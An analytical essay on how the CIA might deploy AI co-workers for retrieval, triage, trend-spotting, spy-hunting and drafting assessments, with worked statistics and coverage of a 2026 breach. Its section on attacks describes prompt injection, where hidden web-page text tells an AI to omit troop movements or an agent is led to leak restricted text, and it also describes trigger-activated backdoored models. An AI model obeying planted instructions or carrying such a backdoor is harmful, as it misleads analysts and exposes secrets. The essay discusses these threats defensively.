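Suppose the CIA has a listening device in the office of the admiral who commands the coastal navy, and it keeps the transcripts in a compartment that the analyst on the port case isn't cleared for. Because of a fault in the filter, the model receives a transcript and writes, "The navy will sail on 9 March."

The platform has not shown the analyst any secret document, and it might even have removed the citation. But the analyst has read everything else about the port and can see that neither a clerk nor a satellite could have supplied an exact date, so the CIA must have someone or something close to the admiral. If the date goes into a paper with a few hundred readers, each of them can make the same inference, and so can a foreign service that gets a copy.

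Leaks can also be subtler. An analyst who sees the notice "14 further results are outside your access" learns that a compartment exists and roughly how productive it is. A chart showing that reporting about the admiral tripled in February reveals the same thing if the software counts reports the analyst can't open. A platform that reuses saved answers to reduce computing time might give one analyst an answer it had prepared for another with wider access, and colleagues can make the same mistake by sharing a chat.

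Filtering before the model reads anything prevents most of this, but without the transcript, the analyst may write in good faith that the navy is probably just dredging. The CIA had this problem long before AI and relies on managers with wider access to catch such mistakes. An assistant with wider access could also catch them by comparing the draft with the material in the compartment, but warning the analyst would reveal that the compartment held something relevant. The warning would have to go to a manager who already has access to the compartment.

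Labels also fail when facts are secret only in combination. Under US classification rules, a compilation of unclassified facts can be classified if together they reveal something that none of them reveals alone. An assistant that can gather 50 unclassified facts about a port in a minute will produce such compilations far more often than a person with a search box, and the rule of copying the most restrictive label would mark every one of them unclassified.

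### Why training on mixed material is harder to control

A report in a database has a label, and software can use that label to block access, but a model's weights have no labels. When engineers train a model on reports together with transcripts from a restricted compartment, the training adjusts the same numbers for both. Nobody can afterwards identify what came from the transcripts and switch it off for users outside the compartment.

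The agency could train the model to refuse questions about the transcripts, but this wouldn't reliably protect them, since researchers have got commercial models to repeat long passages of their training text word for word. It could restrict the model to people who belong to every compartment in the training material, but there might be too few of them to justify the cost. Or it could train a separate model for each combination of compartments, of which ten compartments would produce 1,024. Engineers can reduce the amount of training by creating a small add-on set of weights for each compartment and loading only the ones a user is entitled to, though they would still have to test how the add-ons behave together.

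Withdrawing a report from a trained model is a less obvious problem. Intelligence agencies sometimes recall a raw report, for instance after learning that the source made it up. With retrieval, an administrator deletes the report from the index and the next answer won't use it. But a model trained on the report may keep repeating the false claim until engineers train a new one, and it gives no citation to show readers where the claim came from.

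A model trained on classified data is also harder to replace. The agency can't send it back to the supplier for repair, and the supplier's next release won't have been trained on that data. This would push the agency to keep an old model longer than it should.

### The wait for new models

Even an unchanged model reaches a classified network late, because engineers have to carry the file across, check it for tampering and adapt it to the network's chips, on top of the usual testing and approval.

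The CIA has published no figure for this delay. It can't be inferred from the agency's acquisition times, because a new version from an existing supplier may not need a new purchase. If the supplier released a new model every four months, analysts would always be using one between six and ten months old, even if testing and approval took only six months.

Retrieval reduces the effect of a model's age, since it can supply fresh reports to an old model as easily as to a new one. But an old model may still name a defence minister who has since lost the job if none of the retrieved passages mention the change, and it will reason less well about conflicting evidence than the model the analyst uses at home. This gap also creates a security problem, because an analyst with a deadline could be tempted to put a disguised version of a work question to the better public model, which would send information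 about the CIA's interests to a company's servers.

### The Directorate of Mission Systems and the data sprint

The Directorate of Mission Systems is the office most likely to run all this, although no official has publicly assigned it the AI co-workers. Its predecessor, the Directorate of Digital Innovation, dated from 2015. The agency created it to understand, use and respond to new digital technology, according to the CIA's *Creating the Future of Intelligence with DDI*. Ratcliffe's reorganisation narrowed that very broad job. He moved offensive hacking to the Center for Cyber Intelligence, which he made a mission center, as FedScoop's *CIA restructures tech, acquisition offices for the age of AI* reported. Ratcliffe called that center the sword and the new directorate the shield. He didn't say in the speech who had taken over the open-source work, so it's unclear who would put a co-worker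 into the platforms that analysts use for public material.

Retrieval depends on the directorate's "data sprint". One database might record the date of the clerk's report about the eastern basin as 3/4, which an American reads as March 4 and most of the world reads as April 3. Another might hold a second copy of the report under a different number, so that a model counts one clerk as two sources. Standardising means agreeing on a format for dates, places, sources and report numbers, then converting old records to it, which is slow because a machine can't always tell what an officer meant by a careless entry in 2009.

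The labels matter most, because a retrieval system can filter reports only as accurately as they are labeled. If an office marked its restricted reports with a note in the text instead of in the proper field, the filter would let them through. If another office restricted everything to be safe, its reports would not appear in anyone else's answers. Connecting databases makes both faults worse, because mislabeled reports that only one office could open before the connection can then be retrieved by any analyst's question.

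Ratcliffe gave no end date for the sprint and didn't say how many databases it covers or how much of their content already meets the standard. Those figures would probably be a better guide to whether the agency can meet its 2028 target than the number of models it has bought.

Financial incentives may also influence the work. FedScoop reported that Amazon's $1 billion programme, which runs until October 2030, gives agencies credits for moving to its cloud. Older databases are the most likely to be on the agencies' own machines, so the credits could pay for some of the work of connecting them. Using the credits would also put more of the CIA's data with one host.

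### Attacks on the system

Isolating a classified network stops outsiders from logging in over the internet, but documents copied onto it can still contain text that manipulates a language model. The model receives its instructions and its source material as one stream of text and can't reliably tell them apart. A foreign intelligence service could add a sentence to a web page, in white text on a white background, instructing any AI that summarises the page to leave out troop movements. If the CIA copied that page to the classified network, a model could read the sentence months later while answering an analyst's question. This technique is called prompt injection. Unlike planted false information, which is meant to fool the analyst too, the hidden sentence is aimed only at the model, and the analyst never sees it.

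A hidden instruction can only skew the answers of an assistant without tools. An AI agent has tools, so the instruction might lead it to search other databases or paste restricted text into a draft meant for a wider audience. Engineers can strip out invisible text, mark retrieved passages as data, not commands, and require a person's approval before an agent writes or sends anything. They can also test the system by planting instructions of their own. None of these measures stops every attack, so it is safest to give an agent only the access it needs for its task.

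The model may arrive with a hidden fault. A cryptographic fingerprint, a short string computed from the file, can prove that nobody altered the weights after the supplier sent them, but it can't reveal tampering during training. A tampered model could pass every test and misbehave only when a certain phrase appears, such as a particular general's name. Researchers have built models like this on purpose, and ordinary safety training didn't reliably remove the hidden behaviour. Asking a second supplier's model the same question would give the agency some chance of noticing the fault, which is another reason to use several suppliers.

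Thieves and insiders are also a risk. Theft of an unchanged commercial model's weights would hurt the supplier more than the CIA, but the weights of a model trained on secrets could reveal those secrets. The search index and the logs are worth stealing under any design. An insider with legitimate access gains the most from retrieval. Someone who wants to betray the CIA's sources in the port once had to know which files to open, but may now be able to ask for a summary of all of them. The log of those requests may expose the insider if somebody reads it in time.

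The agencies' technology chiefs expect attacks to get worse, and at a conference in August 2026 they warned that AI agents could become better than people at cyberattacks (Bennet, 2026, *Intelligence Community CIOs Warn Autonomous AI Agents Are Reshaping Cyber Threat Landscape*). Three months later, hackers apparently used such agents against an analysis system that the CIA relied on.

### The breach of November 2026

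The New York Times was the first to report, on 24 November, that the CIA and at least two other agencies had found an intrusion into an open-source intelligence analysis system, a network used to find insights in public and unclassified material. The Straits Times republished the report as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026). Two of the newspaper's sources named the others as ODNI and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps. The sources said the breach had exposed some unclassified information but had not put classified material at risk.

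Two other outlets did their own reporting on the breach. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quoted a source who said the exposure was limited and "no other systems are currently at risk". One person confirmed the breach to DiMolfetta, and another said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems.

The official statements are less detailed and come from unnamed officials. The CIA declined to comment to the Times and to Starks, but a CIA official told the Washington Examiner that the agency had resolved "a disruption to an unclassified network" and that classified systems were not affected. Inquisitr's *CIA suffers cyberattack that exposed unclassified data, AP reports* (2026) quotes this along with a similar statement from an ODNI official. The word "disruption" understates an intrusion. Neither statement mentions stolen or exposed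 data, so that claim relies on anonymous sources who were not speaking for their agencies.

In November, investigators did not know who was responsible, though early signs pointed to China. By 4 December, officials were "quite confident" that hackers affiliated with China had broken in, according to Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026), which cites a second Times story. The officials have not published their evidence, and Beijing routinely denies such accusations.

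The hackers are believed to have used Artex, a tool that a Chinese engineer released in July 2026 for cyberdefence and that others adapted for attacks. *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tool uses AI agents to automate steps that people used to do, and that it typically launches many attacks on known, unpatched flaws. It relies entirely on outside models. Joe Lin, who runs an American company that makes offensive cyber tools, said that users of such tools give up stealth and depth for speed. If Lin is right, a quick, noisy break-in would fit the sources' claim of limited exposure, but this is a guess.

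Nobody has publicly said how the hackers got in, how long they stayed or what they copied. No outlet has named the system. Osiris, the CIA's AI tool for open sources, is an obvious candidate, but the agencies may share several systems that fit the description. It is also unknown whether the system contained a language model.

Ben Bernstein of the security company Huntress told Starks why an unclassified system is still worth attacking. Its news stories and satellite images are not secret, but an intruder who can see analysts' searches learns what the United States is watching and what it is missing. Bernstein was speaking generally and had no inside knowledge of this breach. The risk is greater with an AI co-worker, because people type only a few words into a search box but explain themselves to an assistant. A search for "Eastern basin berths" could come from a shipping clerk. An intruder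 who read "Could the navy use its March exercise as cover for a landing on the island?" would learn what worries the CIA, and would see the analyst's name beside the question in the log.

A classified network protects such logs much better. Open-source platforms need an internet connection to work, and if "all" analytic platforms includes them, the CIA will have to decide how much of each conversation to keep there and for how long.

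## Sorting reports, spotting trends and looking for spies

Triage may affect the CIA's conclusions more than any other task Ellis listed, because analysts can't weigh a report they never see. Ellis didn't say how the AI co-workers would do it, but a triage tool generally has to translate foreign material, group related items, rank and summarise them, and flag the urgent ones. In the port case, suppose the clerk's report arrives overnight with the intercepted call, the satellite image and 40 newspaper stories.

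Translation comes first, and every later step depends on it. If the contractor in the call says the navy "might close the basin" and the software translates this as "is closing the basin", the ranking will treat a guess as a plan. The platform should keep the original beside the English so that someone who knows the language can check the translation.

The software then groups items about the same event by comparing their embeddings, as it does in retrieval. If 38 of the 40 newspaper stories are copies of one news agency's dispatch, the analyst sees one entry for those 38. Mistakes in grouping can change how many sources a claim appears to have, as when the software merges reports from two clerks or lists one clerk's story twice.

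A language model can rank the items by scoring each one against the office's written priorities. Alternatively, people can label some old documents as important or irrelevant, and a model trained on those labels sorts the rest. GovCIO Media's *AI Helping to Refine Intelligence Analysis* describes NSA researchers exploring this kind of sorting. A trained model copies the choices of the people who labelled its examples, so if past crises in the region all began with missile tests, it may give a low score to a report about berth bookings.

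Readers often decide from the summary whether to open the report. "Port source describes berth closures" is accurate but leaves out the island. *PSEBench* (2026), a test of language models on reports of patient safety incidents, found that omissions like this are common. Of the rules and recommendations the leading models cited, 74 to 89% were correct, but the models cited only 52 to 68% of those that applied.

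Flagging a report interrupts someone, so it should require a higher score than placing the report near the top of the queue. Bajak (2024) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* that the CIA was already using AI to flag developments before generative AI arrived. The software alerted analysts outside working hours to potentially important developments. It couldn't describe them because the description would have been classified, so it only told analysts to come in and look.

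### Osiris and the NSA's plans

Osiris is the closest thing to an AI co-worker that the CIA has discussed in public. The agency's Open Source Enterprise, which works with public and commercially available information, developed the chatbot. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that it would cite its sources, which most commercial products didn't do at the time, and that the FBI, the NSA and the military would also get it.

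By May 2024, thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, according to Bajak. It wrote annotated summaries and let analysts ask further questions through the chatbot. It ran on models from several companies, and the CIA was trying out all the major models without committing to any. Two years later, Ellis told suppliers that the agency would spread its purchases.

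In *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Ewbank stressed that Osiris "does not produce analytic products". It helps specialists make sense of large volumes of material, and they can use the chatbot to question their assumptions or explore other scenarios. Ewbank ran digital innovation at the CIA until early 2024, so she knew the system well but also had reason to be proud of it. The AI co-workers would go further by working on secret reports and drafting key judgments.

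Having thousands of users is a good sign, but it doesn't show how often the summaries leave out something important. The evidence for an earlier success has a similar gap. In 2019, Rhombus Power sorted unclassified data on the Chinese fentanyl trade for US intelligence. Bajak reported that, compared with human analysts working alone, the company found twice as many companies and 400% more people engaged in illegal or suspicious trade. But Bajak didn't report how many of the extra names were right, so we can't tell whether the longer lists were better.

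The NSA has similar plans, but it has far more material to sort because it intercepts communications. In September 2026 its cybersecurity chief said that AI would help analysts triage data and find anomalies, and that tasks that now take days or weeks would go "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). A month earlier the agency's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that a human would always have to "double-, triple-check" the models' output, ExecutiveGov reported. Kosiba was talking about complying with the law. Applying his rule to triage would conflict with the promise of speed, because analysts would still have to review everything the tool had set aside.

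The NSA is also reported to be reorganising around AI. Its former director Paul Nakasone thought this was probably necessary but warned that many of its staff are nearing retirement (Otto, 2026, *Former NSA chief Nakasone says agency overhaul is ‘probably needed’*). That matters for triage because experienced analysts are the best people to label the examples that a sorting model learns from.

The CIA's reports from human sources need a different kind of ranking, one that takes into account the notes about each source. A tool that ignored those notes might rank a stranger's dramatic rumour above the clerk's dull but first-hand account of the bookings.

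### What a tool saves and what it misses

On a hypothetical day, 10,000 reports arrive and 20 of them are important. A triage tool passes 500 to the analysts, including 19 of the important ones.

| | Important | Unimportant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to analysts | 19 | 481 | 500 |
| Set aside | 1 | 9,499 | 9,500 |

Recall is the share of important reports that the tool finds, here 19 out of 20, or 95%. Precision is the share of flagged reports that are important, here 19 out of 500, or 3.8%. This is low, but 500 reports picked at random would contain only one important report on average. Accuracy, the share of all reports sorted correctly, is useless here because a tool that flagged nothing would score 99.8%, while this one scores about 95%.

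Researchers often combine recall (*R*) and precision (*P*) into a single score, F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), which is 1 for a perfect tool and only 0.07 for the tool in the example. F1 gives recall and precision equal weight, but an intelligence agency might be willing to read 25 irrelevant reports to find one that warns of an attack.

At two minutes a report, reading all 10,000 would take 333 hours, a full day's work for about 42 people. Reading 500 would take under 17 hours, so two people could nearly finish in a day.

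Analysts miss one important report a day, which is much harder to notice than the 481 false alarms. An analyst who opens a false alarm sees at once that it's useless and can complain, but the missed report is among 9,500 others that nobody opens. Having staff read 500 of those at random would double their workload and give them only a 5% chance of finding it.

Staff can check for missed reports with less work. They can add old reports of known importance to the stream and count how many the tool passes on, or read the reports it ranked just below the cutoff. After a surprise, they can also check where the tool ranked the reports that pointed to it, though by then it's too late to warn anyone.

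Whether one miss a day is acceptable depends on how many important reports analysts miss now. If they find 15 of the 20 with keyword searches, the tool is an improvement. But the tool's misses are probably more alike than the analysts'. Thirty analysts with different habits overlook different things, whereas one tool may bury every report about port bookings, for every analyst, until someone changes it.

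*Analytical Search* (2026) argues that systems which gather evidence for analysis should favour recall, because missing a critical piece often does more damage than some extra noise. A document that looks barely relevant alone may become essential when combined with others, as the clerk's report might if troops gathered near the port. In the example, passing on 1,000 reports instead of 500 might catch the twentieth but would add 17 hours of reading. I would accept the extra reading for an invasion but not for a trade dispute, so the cut-off should differ between offices.

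### What tests of sorting have found

*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested four language models on similar work in cybersecurity. The models had to accept or reject each of 488 articles that Microsoft's security experts had already scored, and give the accepted ones a priority. Recall was often above 90%, but precision was typically below 40%, so most of the articles the models accepted should have been rejected. That's a problem for a team whose analysts typically need several hours per incident. The models included GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are now old, and newer ones would probably be more selective.

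*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) found the opposite fault in a test on security alerts. It compared five ways of using a language model to decide which alerts deserve an analyst's attention. The simplest method, a single direct prompt, performed best. Its F1 score of 0.744 implies a precision of about 99%, but it dismissed 40.4% of the alerts that came from real attacks. Another method sent analysts only 8.5% of all alerts, the lightest workload in the study, but dismissed 54.2% of the real attacks. A manager who judged the tools by time saved would have chosen that method. Using more computing power for repeated answers or self-review didn't help.

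In *PSEBench*, most models tended to flag, so recall was high and the better models stood out by their precision. Because results vary this much, the CIA can't rely on a supplier's score from another field. It would have to test each model on old CIA reports whose importance later became clear.

The savings can also be much smaller than in the example of 10,000 reports. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) measured how many reports of software flaws people had to check to find 90% of the exploitable ones. With a language model's ranking, they needed 74 checks, 31% fewer than the 107 expected in random order. Even a perfect ranking would have required about 60 checks, because so many of the reports were exploitable. Triage saves the most time when important items are rare, but that is also when missed items are hardest to find.

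### When a trend isn't real

A chart might show that sightings of supply ships at a port in the eastern basin tripled, from two in January to six in February. But if satellites photographed the port four times in January and 12 times in February, the ships appeared in half the images both months. The apparent increase would come from taking more photographs, and the tool could avoid this error by dividing the sightings by the number of images.

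Public sources have the same problem on a larger scale. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared English-language news coverage with records of political violence and protest in 22 countries from 2020 to early 2026. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many. A tool that counted headlines would badly underestimate the fighting in Myanmar. The event records also draw on news reports, so they probably miss events in places with few journalists.

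Repetition can create a false trend too. The port supervisor might share his guess about the island with the clerk, a cousin and a journalist. The clerk tells the CIA, the cousin tells an allied service that passes it on, and the journalist publishes it. The platform now holds three differently worded reports that look independent but all rest on one man's guess. Grouping reports by similar wording may not connect them. The analyst has to ask the offices that issued the reports where each source got the information.

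An adversary may also plant the material. In *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, Zachery Tyson Brown compared analysis to a jigsaw puzzle in which someone keeps stealing your pieces and adding pieces from another puzzle. Language models make this easier, because one person can now produce a false story in 50 different styles. Stolen search records, the risk that Bernstein described to Starks, would also help an adversary find subjects analysts know little about, where they have little to compare a false story with.

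A panel at the summit where Ellis spoke treated missing information as a threat alongside misinformation, according to SCSP. If the coastal navy stopped using its radios, the number of intercepted calls would fall, and a tool might classify this as calm when the navy was hiding its preparations. The panel's experts recommended using small language models, trained on carefully checked data, to detect attempts at manipulation. These might catch crude forgeries, but a well-made false report reads like a true one. Comparing the report with something hard to fake, such as real ships in the basin, is safer.

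### Warning of crises

Strategic warning means telling policymakers early that a danger such as an invasion is growing. It's the most valuable task a trend-spotting tool could help with, but the evidence that AI can do it is weak. Rhombus Power used generative AI to predict Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine four months ahead with 80% certainty, according to Bajak. That is impressive if true, but one correct forecast isn't enough to judge the method. You would also need to see the company's other forecasts made with 80% certainty, about a fifth of which should have been wrong.

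*Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, a joint report by SCSP and Britain's Alan Turing Institute (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025), found that no AI system could then reliably predict geopolitical flashpoints, for two main reasons. Wars and coups are rare and poorly recorded, and most datasets contain only dozens or hundreds of examples. Their outbreak also often depends on a leader's decision, which may be impulsive and is hard to foresee even with good secret intelligence.

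They also pointed out that a correct forecast can be useless. Policymakers learn nothing new from a model that rates Denmark as stable and Niger as unstable two years from now. Models that forecast the location of events such as troop movements are more specific, but they predict only days or weeks ahead.

In Nemkova's test, two language models predicted, for each of 660 cases, whether deaths from armed conflict in one country over 30 days would exceed 130% of the recent level. Such an escalation occurred in 132 cases. Llama 3.3 predicted escalation in all 210 cases from the countries with the least news coverage. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland, so it missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023. The models seemed to base their predictions on a country's reputation instead of what was happening there.

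A simple statistical formula, using 11 measures of recent violence and no country names, reached an F1 of 0.402. Llama scored 0.374 and GPT-4o scored 0.333, which is what always predicting escalation would score. The comparison was unfair at first because the language models got only the country's name and the dates. Nemkova then gave them three months of event counts, and their overall scores fell to 0.252 and 0.168. The counts still lacked the formula's figures on deaths, so this doesn't prove that the models can't use good evidence. The formula wasn't good either. It raised about 22 alarms to catch all five escalations in the four heavily covered countries.

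Both models date from 2024. Current ones are far better at reasoning from figures and may well beat the formula. But better reasoning doesn't add to the number of past wars to learn from, or reveal a decision that a leader hasn't made yet.

Balakrishnan and colleagues thought AI would be more useful for tracking signs of risk and working out what might follow a shock. In the port case, analysts could list what a landing would require, such as troops, landing craft, fuel and cancelled leave, and have the AI co-worker check for them every morning. It would also need to report when nobody had looked, because "no troops in today's images" is reassuring only if a satellite photographed the barracks.

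### Three kinds of spy-hunting

The CIA might use similar tools to identify foreign intelligence officers, vet its own sources or find employees who work for another country, though Ellis isn't on record promising to detect spies. How well these tools work depends heavily on how common the target is in the group being searched.

*Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), an article by a former case officer in the CIA's journal, describes the hunt for foreign officers from the officer's point of view. A case officer might glue a memory card inside a paper cup and drop it in the street for a source to collect. People drop cups in every city every day, and Mulligan doubts that any surveillance system could tell which one matters. But a security service can investigate every cup dropped by someone it already suspects, so AI is much more useful for following known suspects than for watching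 everyone.

For vetting sources, Mulligan cites a system that told liars from truth-tellers with 98% accuracy in a laboratory by analysing faces, eye movements and head positions. He expects it to do worse in the field. Even if it were still 98% accurate for both groups, and 50 of 1,000 sources were inventing their information, it would flag 49 liars and 19 honest sources, so 72% of its flags would be right. A flag would therefore justify looking more closely at a source, but not dropping them.

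Mulligan also suggests that an AI officer could make first contact with walk-ins, people who turn up and offer secrets. Most are disturbed, lying or sent by a hostile service, but some of the best sources in history were walk-ins. As with triage, the serious mistake is hard to notice, because a station that turns away a real source may never learn what that person knew.

Spies among an agency's own staff are much rarer. The ACLU of Florida says that the NSA already uses AI to monitor its analysts at work, though that could serve other purposes than catching spies. Suppose an agency has 20,000 staff, five of whom are spies, and a tool that detects 90% of spies and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It will flag four or five spies and about 200 innocent people (1% of 19,995). The chance that a flagged person is a spy is

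4.5 / (4.5 + 199.95) ≈ 2.2%,

or about one in 45, even though the tool sounds excellent. If it ran every month and its false alarms fell on different people at random, it would flag more than 2,200 innocent employees at least once in a year. The 90% would also be hard to verify, because an agency can only test a tool on spies it has caught, and the ones it hasn't caught may behave differently.

At 2%, a flag may justify a discreet check of records the agency already holds, such as whether the person's searches fit their assignments. It can't justify suspending them or telling their colleagues, because false suspicion can do lasting harm. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, James Angleton, led a hunt for a Soviet mole that ruined the careers of loyal officers. The government later compensated some of them.

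A second test helps a great deal if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. With the same error rates, it would leave about four spies and two innocent people, so about two in three people flagged twice would be spies. But requiring both flags would catch only 81% of spies. The second test also helps much less if both tests measure the same behaviour. An analyst who works nights during a crisis and opens unusual files might fail both a test based on login times and one based on searches. If half of the innocent people flagged by the first test also failed the second, about 100 would remain alongside the four spies. A check of travel or finances would be more independent than a second AI model analysing the same logs.

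### Fabrication and the value of human sources

AI also makes it easier to pose as a source. Mulligan explains that a fabricator can give a language model the names of colleagues, the structure of an office and his own past reports, and get plausible secrets to sell. He could run the model on his own computer to avoid discovery, and generate photographs and documents to support his story. In the port case, someone who had never worked for the port authority could invent a clerk's job and a steady supply of berth bookings.

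Mulligan nevertheless argues that AI will make human sources more valuable. Suppose a country makes ten fake phone calls for every real one of intelligence value. An eavesdropper who can't tell them apart has a one in 11 chance of picking a real call. A human source might know that a call took place but not what was said. The interception supplies the words, so together they provide something neither could alone. He adds that AI will make interception and satellite analysis cheap for everyone, so secrets that only people can reach will give an agency more of an advantage over its rivals.

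The argument works best for sources the CIA has known for years and whose earlier reports it has been able to check. It is weaker for new sources, because the technology that can fake phone calls can also help a stranger invent a career. Mulligan accepts that human reporting can be faked too, but thinks fakes won't overwhelm it as they might electronic collection. That seems plausible as long as each source still has to meet a case officer, who can ask an unexpected question and then check whether the ships arrived.

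## Drafting and editing assessments

After the analyst in the port case has read the clerk's report and everything else about the eastern basin, someone has to write the paper. Ellis said AI co-workers would help with this too. The help he described ranges from tidying a sentence to proposing the paper's main conclusion, which would leave the analyst much less of the work.

### From tidying sentences to proposing conclusions

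Suppose the finished paper contains this paragraph:

> The navy has reserved every berth in the eastern basin for three weeks in March, according to a source with access to the booking system. Two supply ships are already there, but we have seen no troops gathering. The navy is therefore likely preparing a larger exercise than last year's, and we have moderate confidence that it does not intend to land on the island in March.

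When an analyst writes a clumsy draft and asks the tool to edit it for clarity, the analyst has already picked the evidence, reached the conclusion and decided how certain to sound. Editing can still change the meaning, for instance by cutting "likely" to make a sentence crisper. The platform could prevent this by showing the analyst every change for approval and locking the words that express likelihood and confidence.

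The analyst could instead have typed an outline ("berths reserved, two supply ships, no troops, likely bigger exercise, no landing, moderate confidence") and had the tool turn it into prose. The tool added "but" and "therefore", which were not in the outline. Readers will take "therefore" to mean that the conclusion follows from the three facts before it, but the analyst may have relied mainly on something else, such as the navy's habit of holding an exercise every March.

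When the tool summarizes reports, it also selects the evidence. The analyst asks it to summarize the information about the port in 30 reports, then writes the paragraph from that summary. If the summary omits the contractor's complaint about dredging, the paragraph reads just as well, and the analyst never considers the dredging explanation.

Finally, the analyst could give the tool the reports and ask for key judgments. The tool would then select the evidence, connect it, and choose the levels of probability and confidence, such as "likely" rather than "very likely" and "moderate" rather than "low". The analyst would accept, change or reject the result.

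All four methods could produce the same paragraph, so a reader can't tell which one the analyst used. The table shows who makes the first attempt at each choice.

| Choice | Editing | Outline to prose | Summarising | Proposing key judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which reports matter | Analyst | Analyst | Tool | Tool |
| How the evidence fits together | Analyst | Both | Both | Tool |
| What to conclude | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Tool |
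| How certain to sound | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst | Tool |

### Does the tool do the thinking?

Ellis's claim that AI "won't do the thinking for our analysts" holds for editing but is hard to reconcile with the last column of the table. Pfaff (2026), in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, says the core of analysts' work is sense-making, which includes detecting patterns, forming hypotheses, deciding between competing interpretations and assessing confidence. A tool that proposes a key judgment from raw reports has to do some version of all four.

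Pfaff would object to that description, because she holds that AI cannot think. One of her reasons is that language models, when asked, answer that they can generate patterns but not new knowledge. This is weak evidence, because a model's description of itself largely reflects what people have written about such models. Current models also solve problems that demand a great deal of reasoning from a person. But the argument about Ellis's claim doesn't depend on whether AI can think, because an analyst who approves a conclusion that the software reached hasn't done the thinking.

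The best defence of Ellis is that a draft is only a suggestion. Junior analysts have always drafted papers for senior colleagues to correct, and nobody says the senior colleagues have stopped thinking. But a manager can ask a junior analyst why the draft says "likely" and usually learn something from the answer. This works less well with a model. *After the Intelligence Cycle*, a Cipher Brief article by practitioners building an intelligence team around AI, warns that a model's account of its reasoning isn't a reliable record of how it reached a conclusion. The model may give a convincing reason for "likely" that had nothing to do with why it chose the word.

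Ellis's phrase "help draft key judgments" could mean that either the analyst or the tool reaches a conclusion first. The order matters because analysts who see the tool's conclusion first will tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. If an analyst has already decided on "larger exercise, likely" and wants help with the wording, the thinking is done before the tool is involved. The platform could ask for the analyst's own conclusion and level of certainty before it shows a draft. This would take a minute and leave a record of how often analysts changed their minds after seeing the tool's draft.

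The order also matters to policymakers. Martin argues that they delegate sense-making to analysts. If the tool goes first, the analyst passes part of that job to a machine, and an official with ten minutes to read the paper cannot tell that this has happened.

### The first AI-generated intelligence report

The CIA may already have let software write all of the intelligence report that Ellis mentioned in his speech. The report may date from 2025, because Defense One mentions it in a sentence about the agency's projects that year.

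Politico's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze* (2026) called the report "autonomous". That is closer to Semafor's account, in which no people were involved, than to SCSP's description of it as "AI-assisted", but Semafor gave no evidence beyond Ellis's remarks.

These descriptions may be less contradictory than they look. If an officer chose the source material, started the program, and read and released the result, but the software wrote every word, a journalist might call the process autonomous while the host might call it assisted.

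The kind of document matters more. A technologist who attended the speech wrote in Legal Tech Monitor that the report was a milestone for the Directorate of Operations. If so, it was probably a raw report, because that directorate handles sources and leaves finished assessments to the Directorate of Analysis. In the port case, the software might put the case officer's notes on the clerk into the standard format and add a title. This would save the officer some typing, but the software wouldn't have to work out what the navy intends. If software wrote a finished assessment autonomously, that would be a much bigger step, because it would have weighed the sources and issued key judgments.

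A raw report seems slightly more likely than a finished assessment. Intelligence officers often say "report" for raw material and "assessment" for analysis, and the directorate named in this account would be an odd detail to make up. But no other account names the directorate, and this one also describes planned triage tools as if they were already running.

We know only that Ellis said AI had generated a report and that the CIA had never done this before. Nobody has published what the report was about, who read it or how many changes people made to it, and we don't know whether it was accurate.

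### How drafts go wrong

Some unsupported claims come from a model's general knowledge. A draft might say that the navy will hold its exercise in March "as it does every spring", because many navies have a regular season for exercises. The claim could be true, but none of the analyst's reports support it. The Next Wave (2025), the NSA's technology journal, calls retrieval, which gives the model real reports to work from, an effective way to generate summaries. Retrieval reduces invention, but the model can still add a plausible phrase that isn't in the reports.

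A citation can also be real but fail to support its sentence. Suppose the draft says that the navy has reserved the berths and recalled its supply ships from the south, with an endnote to the clerk's report. The clerk didn't say where the ships came from, but the sentence would still pass the platform's check on report numbers. A second model could compare the sentence with the report and would probably catch this error, though it would be less reliable at catching a difference in emphasis.

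Caveats tend to disappear gradually. The raw report says the clerk heard from a supervisor, who was guessing, that the bookings might relate to the island. A summary shortens this to "a port source says the bookings may be linked to the island". A draft paragraph based on the summary then says that port sources link the bookings to the island. Each step is a fairly reasonable shortening, so none looks like an error.

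Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured a similar fault in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025). They compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts. A typical error was to turn a finding about the patients in one trial into a claim about patients in general. The models' summaries were nearly five times as likely as summaries by human experts to contain such broad generalisations. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse. The study covered only scientific texts, but intelligence reports also depend on qualifications for much of their meaning.

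A model may also give different answers to the same question, because it usually picks each piece of text at random from several likely continuations. If it writes "likely" 70% of the time and "very likely" 30% of the time, two analysts who submit the same reports will get different wording with probability

2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42.

Former CIA executives Wayne McCool and Bruce Frost discussed this repeatability problem in *Is AI Actually Useful for Intelligence Analysis?*, an episode of the podcast Intel at the Edge. Engineers can make the model always choose the most likely next word, which removes most of the variation. But the model may then give the same wrong answer every time, and a small change in the question can still change the result. The variation is useful for key judgments. If ten runs on the same reports produce six judgments of "likely" and four of "unlikely", the evidence is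 weaker than any one draft suggests.

Small error rates add up over a whole paper. If each sourced sentence in a draft has an independent 2% chance of misstating its source, a paper with 40 sourced sentences has about a 55% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). A reviewer who samples five of those sentences will usually find nothing wrong.

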